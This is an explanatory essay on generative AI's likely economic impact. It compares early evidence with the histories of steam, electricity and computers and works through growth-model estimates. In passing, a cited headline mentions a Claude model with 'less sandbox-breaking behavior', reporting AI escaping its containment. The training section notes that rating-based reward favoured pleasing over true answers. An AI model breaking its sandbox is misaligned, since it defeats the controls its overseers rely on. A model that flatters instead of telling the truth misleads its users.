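# Is ChatGPT the start of a new industrial revolution? How to judge generative AI while it is still early

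## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Generative AI is software that learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other content. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a program that holds written conversations, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Since then, economists, executives and politicians have asked whether generative AI will change the production of goods and services as deeply as steam power and electricity did. The early evidence comes from experiments, company surveys, national statistics, tests and forecasts. It is hard to interpret without first defining "industrial revolution", because people use the phrase for claims of very different size.

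At its launch ChatGPT was a free web page where a user typed a question or request and the program wrote a reply. OpenAI (2022) described the release as a research preview for gathering feedback and listed the program's faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical. It could fail on a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. It also had no internet access and declined questions about current topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In one sample from the launch post, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, while InstructGPT, a slightly older related model, accepted the false premise and described how much Columbus enjoyed the visit.

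The models of late 2026 operate a computer themselves. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its strongest model at the time, describes the model filling in online forms, updating customer records, doing research online and drafting the summary, and building a website and testing its features. Many products now run as AI agents, in which a language model uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. An engineer at Anthropic, a rival company, asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Over eight days more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code, and the prototype works, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.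 The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups had confirmed it. The products still fail at small things, though, and voice chat broke down repeatedly during live demonstrations at OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, as Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reported.

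The number of weekly users grew about twelvefold over roughly three years. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave on stage: 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide. These numbers measure how far the technology has spread but are a poor guide to how much work it does. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose, and reports that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use by July 2025. Help with a recipe or a private letter may be worth a lot to the person who gets it, but it barely shows up in national output figures.

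### How a language model becomes a product

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that developers train to continue text. During training, the program reads passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages, computer code and other writing, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An automatic procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts well, which requires it to learn grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning. At this stage it is not yet an assistant and may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

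OpenAI's launch post describes how the company turned such a model into ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, OpenAI had the model write several replies to the same message, and trainers ranked them by quality. The company used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly a person would rate a reply. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and training made the language model more likely to write replies that scored well. OpenAI repeated this several times.

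This method caused some of ChatGPT's early faults. Trainers tended to prefer long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT became wordy. The method also rewarded replies that people liked, without independently checking whether they were true. Developers have since added training on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code that must pass a test or mathematical problems with known answers. This provides a check in programming and mathematics, but much less of one in fields where answers can't be marked automatically.

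Users get a product, which combines a language model with settings, tools, limits, a price and an interface. The difference between the model and the product matters whenever someone says that "AI" got better or worse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two products that share one model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everybody, with filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research. It offers Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, to organisations that apply and qualify. When a filter in Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A biologist and a novelist who both pay for Fable may therefore form opposite opinions of the same model. Companies can also change a product without changing the model. Looser filters or a faster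 mode improve the product, while a tighter usage limit is a regression, a change that makes a product worse at something it did before.

### Two measures of productivity

Economists mostly judge a technology by its effect on productivity, which they measure in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain.

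Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves a week with 100 hours of work, or 10 loaves an hour. A year later it makes 1,100 loaves in the same 100 hours, so its labour productivity has risen by 10%, to 11 loaves an hour. But the baker has also bought new ovens, and the bakery's capital has grown by 12%. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income, typically about two thirds for labour and one third for capital. Then:

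total factor productivity growth = 10% − (2/3 × 0%) − (1/3 × 12%) = 6%

The ovens account for 4 points of the increase. The other 6 come from something else, perhaps a better recipe or better shift planning. If the baker had bought 30% more ovens and still made 11 loaves per hour of work, the ovens would account for all 10 points and total factor productivity would not have changed.

The distinction matters for AI because data centres count as capital. A country can raise its labour productivity by building many of them, and total factor productivity helps to show whether it gets anything beyond the return on that spending. Labour productivity can also overstate a technology's benefits. If the bakery uses AI to cut its hours from 100 to 95 and still bakes 1,000 loaves, its labour productivity rises by about 5%, but the economy's total output doesn't rise unless the people who worked those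 five hours produce something elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "a new industrial revolution"

In public debate, people use the phrase "new industrial revolution" to warn or boast as often as to forecast. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump told the United Nations that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reported. The same week Altman told the Security Council that AI could bring either a new Renaissance or a new Industrial Revolution of "upheaval and disarray". Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, objected that the original revolution began the greatest improvement in living conditions on record: around 1800 one English child in three died before the age of five, and now about one in 200 does. That dispute is about who gains and who suffers. When the phrase describes the size of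 the change, people can mean any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The most modest claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity is. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the features of such technologies in 1995, and The Economist's *The AI boom* summarises them: many industries use the technology, it has the potential to keep improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. (The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, not "general-purpose technology".) The Economist thought AI was already showing all three features in February 2023, only three months after ChatGPT appeared. Evidence would support the claim if firms in most industries relied on AI for their main work, if AI improved steadily while its cost fell, and if it led to new products or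 methods that nobody could have developed without it. It would count against the claim if heavy use stayed within programming and office writing, if the models stopped improving, or if firms added AI to their existing routines without inventing anything around it. A general-purpose technology does not necessarily bring lasting growth. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists the computer and the internet as general-purpose technologies alongside steam and electricity, but their effect on measured growth was much shorter-lived.

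A bolder claim is that AI will raise productivity growth for decades. Computers did so only briefly. An American productivity boom began in the mid-1990s, long after computers had become common, and faded about ten years later. For the claim to hold, AI would have to keep labour productivity growth above its earlier trend for twenty years or more, in the industries that use AI as well as in those that sell it. A boom that faded within a decade would count against the claim, as would growth that came only from building data centres, without raising total factor productivity. A few flat years at the start would be only weak evidence against it, because firms need time to learn a new technology, and measured productivity can even dip while they do. But if most workplaces use AI daily by the late 2030s and productivity is still growing at its old rate, the claim will be hard to defend.

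Statistics compare growth with the past, but AI's effect should be judged against what growth would have been without it. If the gains from older technologies are running out, AI could matter a great deal and still only hold growth steady.

The strongest claim is that AI will lift growth to a lasting new level, as happened after 1800. Before then, living standards hardly rose from one century to the next; Koopman notes that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Afterwards, growth became normal in industrial countries, and output per person in the United States has risen by close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. A similar change now would mean the richest countries growing at, say, 4% or more for generations. Poorer countries have often grown faster than that for a while by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, so their record doesn't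 test the claim. Growth in the richest countries that rose decade after decade, with AI doing much of the inventing, would support the claim, while a spurt of any size followed by a return to 2% would count against it. Four years is too short to confirm that a change is lasting, so early data can only make the claim more or less likely.

### What extra growth adds up to

Forecasts of AI's effect usually come as extra percentage points of growth a year. Small differences between forecasts compound into large ones because each year's growth builds on the last. The table takes an economy with an output of 100 that would grow by 2% a year without AI.

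| Extra growth from AI | Output after ten years | Gain over the path without AI | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 121.9 | none | 35 |
| 0.1 points a year | 123.1 | 1% | 33 |
| 1 point a year | 134.4 | 10% | 23 |
| 10 points a year | 310.6 | 155% | 6 |

An extra tenth of a point of annual growth leaves the economy 1% larger after ten years, a difference that ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide. The computer boom added about one point to American productivity growth while it lasted. If an extra point lasts ten years and then disappears, the economy has had a boom rather than a lasting rise in growth, because it stays about 10% larger than it would have been but grows no faster than before.

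Ten extra percentage points of annual growth would be a far larger increase than the Industrial Revolution brought. Growth rose by two points or less after 1800, and this had a large effect because it lasted so long. At 2% a year, output multiplies about 52 times in 200 years.

### Capability, improvement and economic gain

People arguing about AI often fail to separate how capable the products are now, how fast they will improve and how much the economy will gain. For example, OpenAI has demonstrated GPT-6 Astra filling in a Form 1040, the main American income-tax return. Careful tests can measure the model's present capability, such as how often it gets the form right. Predicting improvement, such as whether next year's version will handle difficult returns, depends on past trends and what drives them.

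The office's gain depends on how its people spend their time. If forms take up a tenth of the working hours, a model that fills them in perfectly and needs no checking frees a tenth of those hours, and output can rise by at most 11%. The rest of the day goes to tasks that AI does not speed up, which economists call bottleneck tasks because they limit the gain. Output rises by the full 11% only if the office finds enough new clients to fill the spare hours.

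An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows extraordinary capability, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Flat productivity statistics are compatible with excellent products that firms have not yet learned to use. The popular line that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use is only a claim that AI will improve, and it would be true even if AI got just 1% better each year.

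## The historical record: how steam, electricity and computers looked in their early years

Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity by much. Four years after any of them appeared, an observer would have found almost no trace of it in national output. Supporters of generative AI often cite this history when early evidence on it looks weak. But plenty of other technologies disappointed at first and kept disappointing, so the comparison only helps if some early sign distinguished them from the ones that eventually succeeded.

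### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built his first working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston into the vacuum. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. James Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. According to Crafts (2004), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, a Newcomen engine before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5 pounds, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2 pounds. This means Newcomen's engine turned roughly 0.6% of the heat in the coal into work, Watt's 1.5% and the early twentieth-century engines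 nearly 10%.

Britain adopted Watt's steam engine slowly, even though it was more than twice as efficient as earlier designs. In 1800 British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines. Steam matched water only in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. One reason was cost. One steam horsepower cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water was still cheaper at many sites. Cornish engineers built high-pressure engines in those years because coal was very expensive in Cornwall. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and cared more about reliability, so they waited to adopt them until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. The yearly cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

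To measure what steam did for the economy, Crafts uses growth accounting, the method of the bakery example, and credits steam with two contributions.

The first comes from extra equipment. Crafts multiplies the growth of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the income share was 2.2%, so extra equipment contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Because the income share was so small, even rapid growth in horsepower added little to the total.

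The second comes from cheaper power, which frees resources for other uses. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. With about 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year. Engines in mines and factories therefore contributed 0.14 points a year in all. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

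| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

*Percentage points added to the yearly growth of British output per worker, from Crafts.*

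Steam contributed almost nothing before 1830 and had its largest effect about a century after Watt's patent. Steamships came last. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, but early engines burned so much coal that the fuel took up space needed for cargo. Even in 1870, steam voyages were unprofitable beyond about 3,500 miles.

The British economy as a whole also grew slowly during the classic Industrial Revolution. Output rose by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and by 1.7% from 1780 to 1831, but the workforce was growing too. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker grew by only about 0.4% a year in the second period. Total factor productivity grew by 0.3% a year. An earlier generation of historians had estimated 1.3% for 1800–1830, so even experts looking back 150 years saw a surge that later research did not find. Output per worker then grew by more than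 1% a year from 1831 to 1873, and steam accounted for about a quarter of that growth.

These estimates don't settle how much poorer Britain would have been without steam. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that, without a new technology, investors would have earned a normal return on something else, so only the efficiency gain should count. That would halve steam's peak contribution, to about 0.2 points. But the estimates may be too low after 1850, because Crafts leaves out spillovers such as the larger factories and denser industrial towns that better engines may have encouraged. He thinks spillovers were negligible before then, partly because inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Steam was also only part of the Industrial Revolution. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes the entire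 speed-up in output per worker to technological change as a whole, with steam's share small and late.

### Electricity

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard parallel for a technology that seems slow to produce benefits. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) notes that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach 50%. In 1900, Edison's light bulb (1879) and first generating stations (1881) were about as old as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were in 1990. Only 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

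*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory around 1880, which had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

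At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but its floor looked the same.

In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. They could switch off idle departments, and they typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so this saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

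The large gains came when factories put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor, roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 the Columbia professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found output rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed the motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old shafts.

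Some engineers understood the benefit by 1901, but most factories took another twenty years to act on it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that firms' existing buildings and machines still worked, so replacing them early did not pay. Machine tools also had to change, because their makers had designed them for belts. Putting a motor on every machine was expensive too, because each motor had to cope with its machine's heaviest load. A factory therefore needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as it did when one motor drove a group of machines. Cheap power from outside suppliers also arrived late. In 1909 manufacturers still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914. Some power companies provided expertise as well as electricity.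 From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and planned the installation free of charge.

The table shows electricity's share of factory power, from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), alongside the growth of output per hour in the same factories.

| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machinery | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
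|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

For thirty years, productivity growth slowed while electricity spread. Then, in the 1920s, output per hour rose by almost three quarters. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in that decade, which points to a shared cause.

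Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrified factories, this new labour market and a good climate for investment. Crediting it all to electric motors would overstate what a general-purpose technology does by itself.

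### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. By one careful measure, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989 (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*).

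Economists offered three explanations, all of which have returned in the debate about AI. Some thought the statistics missed gains such as all-night telephone reservations. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, which were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. David argued that computers would pay off after a long and costly reorganisation, as electricity had. In 1979, computers and related office machines supplied only 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment. By 1990, computers alone supplied 13.8%. By that measure, offices in the late 1980s were roughly as far along with computers as factories had been with electricity in 1900.

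David also described how a personal computer can use up the time it saves. Writing a business letter now involved choosing a format, following the company's style sheet, storing a copy and getting help when the machine failed. Few firms measured whether the whole task had become quicker.

Crafts questions whether there was much of a paradox. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam's largest contribution to British growth. American statisticians give more credit for improvements in computer quality than historians can give for improvements in steam engines, but Crafts's rough correction for this would still leave computers ahead. In his view, people had expected too much too soon.

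The gains arrived in the mid-1990s. American output per hour outside farming grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. The contribution of computers and related equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. A good part of that contribution came from the firms that made the equipment. They produced about 2.5% of output but contributed 0.77 points because they were improving so quickly. Around 2004, productivity growth fell back to roughly 1.5% a year and stayed near that rate for the next fifteen years. The optimists of 1987 were right that a boom would come, but few expected it to end within a decade.

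Measured from Watt's patent, steam took about 80 years to have its main effect. Electricity took about 40 years from the first power stations, and computers about 25 from the microprocessor. It is tempting to continue the series and give AI ten or fifteen years. But the lags depend on where the count begins. From Newcomen's first engine, steam took almost 140 years, and the count for AI could start with ChatGPT in 2022 or with the first AI programs of the 1950s. The cases support a looser conclusion. The delay lasted as long as it took to rebuild the work around the technology. (Economists call the early dip in measured productivity, and the rise after it, the productivity J-curve.)

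### Technologies that stalled

Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded. Drawing conclusions only from successes is called survivorship bias, and it makes a slow start look like a promising sign. Suppose that 100 new technologies attract great hopes and that five of them eventually transform the economy. If those five and 90 of the other 95 all have no visible effect on economic statistics after four years, then the lack of an effect raises a technology's chance of success only from 5% to 5.3%.

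The idea of a general-purpose technology carries some of this bias. Under the definition Crafts uses, such a technology "eventually comes to be widely used", so a failure can never qualify. Other scholars have added lasers, the factory system and the internet to the list of these technologies, but David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

Supersonic airliners are a clear example of a technology that stalled. Concorde, a British and French aircraft, began carrying passengers in January 1976 and cut the flight from London to New York to about three and a half hours. Its capability was never in doubt, but an observer in 1976 could already see most of what would hold it back. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and oil prices had jumped in 1973.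 That year the United States had also banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out many of the best routes. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde. Only 14 entered airline service, no improved model followed, and the last one retired in 2003.

Nuclear power is a harder case, because it works and still produces about 9% of the world's electricity. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that electricity would become too cheap to meter. The early signs looked good in the mid-1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse were offering reactors at attractive fixed prices, but the companies lost heavily on those contracts. As builders gained experience, American reactors became more expensive and took longer to finish, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders. Most of this was visible by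 the mid-1970s, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but only to people who looked at the bills for finished plants rather than the sales offers. Prices for AI services can mislead in the same way when companies sell them below cost.

In the third case, a product failed while the technology behind it thrived. During the 1970s many offices bought dedicated word processors, computers that could only prepare documents. They were useful and sold well. According to David, personal computers replaced them in the mid-1980s because personal computers could run new programs from many independent companies, while the makers of word processors had tried to supply all the software themselves. It would have been a mistake to judge electronic writing by the fate of those machines, and it could be a similar mistake to judge generative AI by the fate of ChatGPT.

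### The early signs that differed

Steam engines and computers differed from Concorde partly in what improved. Steam engines steadily delivered more power per pound of coal, which was what their buyers paid for. Computers improved even faster, and Crafts notes that steam had nothing like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Concorde led on speed, but airlines needed lower fuel costs per seat, and those costs did not fall.

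Falling cost is a useful but unreliable sign of progress, because a flat average can hide improvement where it is most needed. Many technologies get cheaper as production grows, though reactors in the United States broke that pattern early. But steam power for a Lancashire mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, even though experiments in Cornwall were producing better engines, which by the early 1830s were saving about £84,000 worth of coal a year.

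The clearest difference from Concorde and nuclear reactors is that people other than the inventors found many of the uses for steam, electric motors and personal computers. Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines, and other people later put steam to work in mills, railways and ships. Printers were among the first factory owners to buy electric motors, because they wanted steady speed and clean rooms, and in 1889 they owned more than a quarter of all motor capacity in American manufacturing. Outside programmers gave the personal computer most of its value. Hardly anyone could experiment with a Concorde or a reactor, because both were huge, expensive and tightly regulated, and only their builders could change them. ChatGPT is closer to the motor and the personal computer, since anyone can try it on a new task at almost no cost.

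Complementary inventions followed from those uses. Steam needed better boilers and, for ships, cheap steel. Electricity needed steam turbines in the power stations and new machine tools in the factories, and computers needed packaged software and networks. In all three cases people outside the original industry spent their own money on these inventions. That is stronger evidence than enthusiasm, because they would lose the money if they were wrong, but it is not proof. David warns that some of the money always goes into "blind alleys", and a new technology can hold productivity back while firms explore them.

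Few of these signs were visible after four years. Four years after his patent, Watt had not sold an engine. Four years after Edison's first power stations, the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower had only just come on the market. The six cases are also a weak basis for any rule, because the people who picked them already knew how each one ended. A fair test would list every technology that raised great hopes in a given year, say 1970, and follow what happened to each, including those that nobody remembers.

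## Growth models: how gains on single tasks add up to national output

History offers only a handful of cases, so economists also estimate AI's effect by asking which tasks it can do, how much it saves on each, and what the savings add up to across the economy. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to more than ten points. Most of the difference comes from the numbers they put into their models, and the rest from how they think the tasks depend on one another.

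### Adding up the savings

The best-known calculation comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 2024 estimated what AI would do for American productivity over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of output in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour share

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up. The labour share is the part of a task's cost that goes to workers. The formula includes it because AI saves workers' time but doesn't change the cost of their buildings and machines.

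In an economy that produces $1,000 of goods and services, Acemoglu would put 20% of output, or $200, in tasks exposed to AI. Using AI pays for itself in tasks worth 23% of that, or $46. Workers' pay accounts for 53.5% of the $46, about $24.60, and AI saves 27% of that pay, about $6.60. The economy can now make the same things for $6.60 less, and the freed workers can make something else. Output rises by 0.66% with the same labour and capital, or 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade.

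Crafts used the same logic for steam, multiplying the fall in the price of a horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. Economists justify this logic with Charles Hulten's 1978 result that a small fall in the cost of one task raises total productivity by that fall times the task's share of output.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used their own inputs in Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8%, about ten times his 0.66%. Acemoglu and Aghion have both since won the Nobel prize in economics, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the gap. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's result would become if he replaced only the input in that row with Aghion and Bunel's.

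| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Result after ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of exposed tasks makes the biggest difference, tripling the estimate by itself. Together with the share worth automating, it raises the estimate from 0.66% to 4.3%. The two camps disagree mainly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and much less about how useful it is where people use it.

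Acemoglu's 20% comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated thousands of job tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is close to the International Monetary Fund's 2024 estimate of the share of jobs in advanced economies that AI could affect. Counting jobs is a looser measure than counting tasks, since a job that AI affects also contains tasks that it doesn't.

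Acemoglu took the share of tasks worth automating from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that replacing workers would pay in only 23% of the vision tasks that software could do. There is good reason to expect a higher share for chatbots, because their costs are very different and the share grows as prices fall. The 27% cost saving is the midpoint between the 40% found in a writing experiment and the 14% found in a customer-support trial. It may be too high. According to Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Acemoglu warns that such evidence comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, and that tasks which depend heavily on context will be harder.

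A model shows what follows from its assumptions. If AI reaches 20% of output, is profitable in a quarter of that and saves a quarter of the labour cost, the gain is small. Choosing between 20% and 60% takes evidence from outside the model, such as prices, surveys and experiments. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) traces the spread of growth estimates to assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how quickly firms adopt it, how far they reorganise and whether it speeds up research.

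The formula has no term for reorganisation. An economist who applied it to factory electrification in 1900 would have counted the savings on coal, less than 1% of total costs, and missed the much larger gain that factories later got by rearranging their floors. Acemoglu could fairly answer that the rearranging took another twenty years and that his estimate covers only ten. The formula also omits new products and faster research.

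### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a fuller model of how three paths of AI progress would affect American output, wages and jobs by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells AI, so the company has a commercial interest in how people see the technology's prospects. The five economists call the scenarios illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. They publish every input, which makes the work easy to check, and Anthropic runs a web page where anyone can change the inputs.

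The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, office work and the professions, and AI affects only this group's tasks. The other 38% include builders, electricians and cleaners. AI can either help a worker with a task or do the task alone, and in the second case the work moves from labour to capital.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
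|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
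| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Inputs above, results below, from Korinek and colleagues.*

The first three rows work as in Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of that work, so it takes part in 12% of all work. The paper measures the saving on a logarithmic scale, where a productivity gain of 57% becomes 0.45. With a labour share of 60%:

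0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Total factor productivity rises by about 3%, and GDP rises by 8.3%. GDP rises more because the automated work needs equipment. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than without AI, and capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra equipment adds roughly 5.5 points to GDP. Slightly higher unemployment reduces the gain a little. Most of the additional output comes from spending on machines, and much of that spending would go to data centres.

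The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's older estimate, but reaches them by 2030. The older estimate by Aghion and Bunel has AI doing 30% of all work, as in the extreme scenario. Their gain is about half as large because they expect AI to save less on each task, and they expect the gain to take ten years.

Korinek and colleagues base the starting point of their three scenarios on data, but their values for 2030 are assumptions. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work tasks, based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude for their jobs, and that people used AI for about 10% of that work, based on a US Census Bureau survey of firms. The scenarios are almost the same until 2027, and the economists write that today's data can't rule out any of them. Korinek, who works at Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are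 growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

The results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well for AI. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 6.4% higher instead of 8.3% if investors supply capital slowly, and 10% higher if they supply any amount at the going return. In the extreme scenario, the same range of assumptions gives gains of 21% to 43%.

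Income shifts from workers to owners of capital in all three cases. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is about a third larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Wages end up 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations.

The model leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. It has no robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It has no recessions or financial crises, and laid-off workers who spend less don't cause further layoffs elsewhere. It also leaves out politics, including any limits on data centres. AI has little effect on research in the model. In the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because the model assumes that AI helps research only by making the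 country richer, which pays for a larger research budget, and that new ideas don't improve AI in return. The economists say the true effect is probably larger.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lists open criticisms from outside economists who read a draft. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. A few doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. Acemoglu was among the readers, but Anthropic did not ask any of them to endorse the conclusions.

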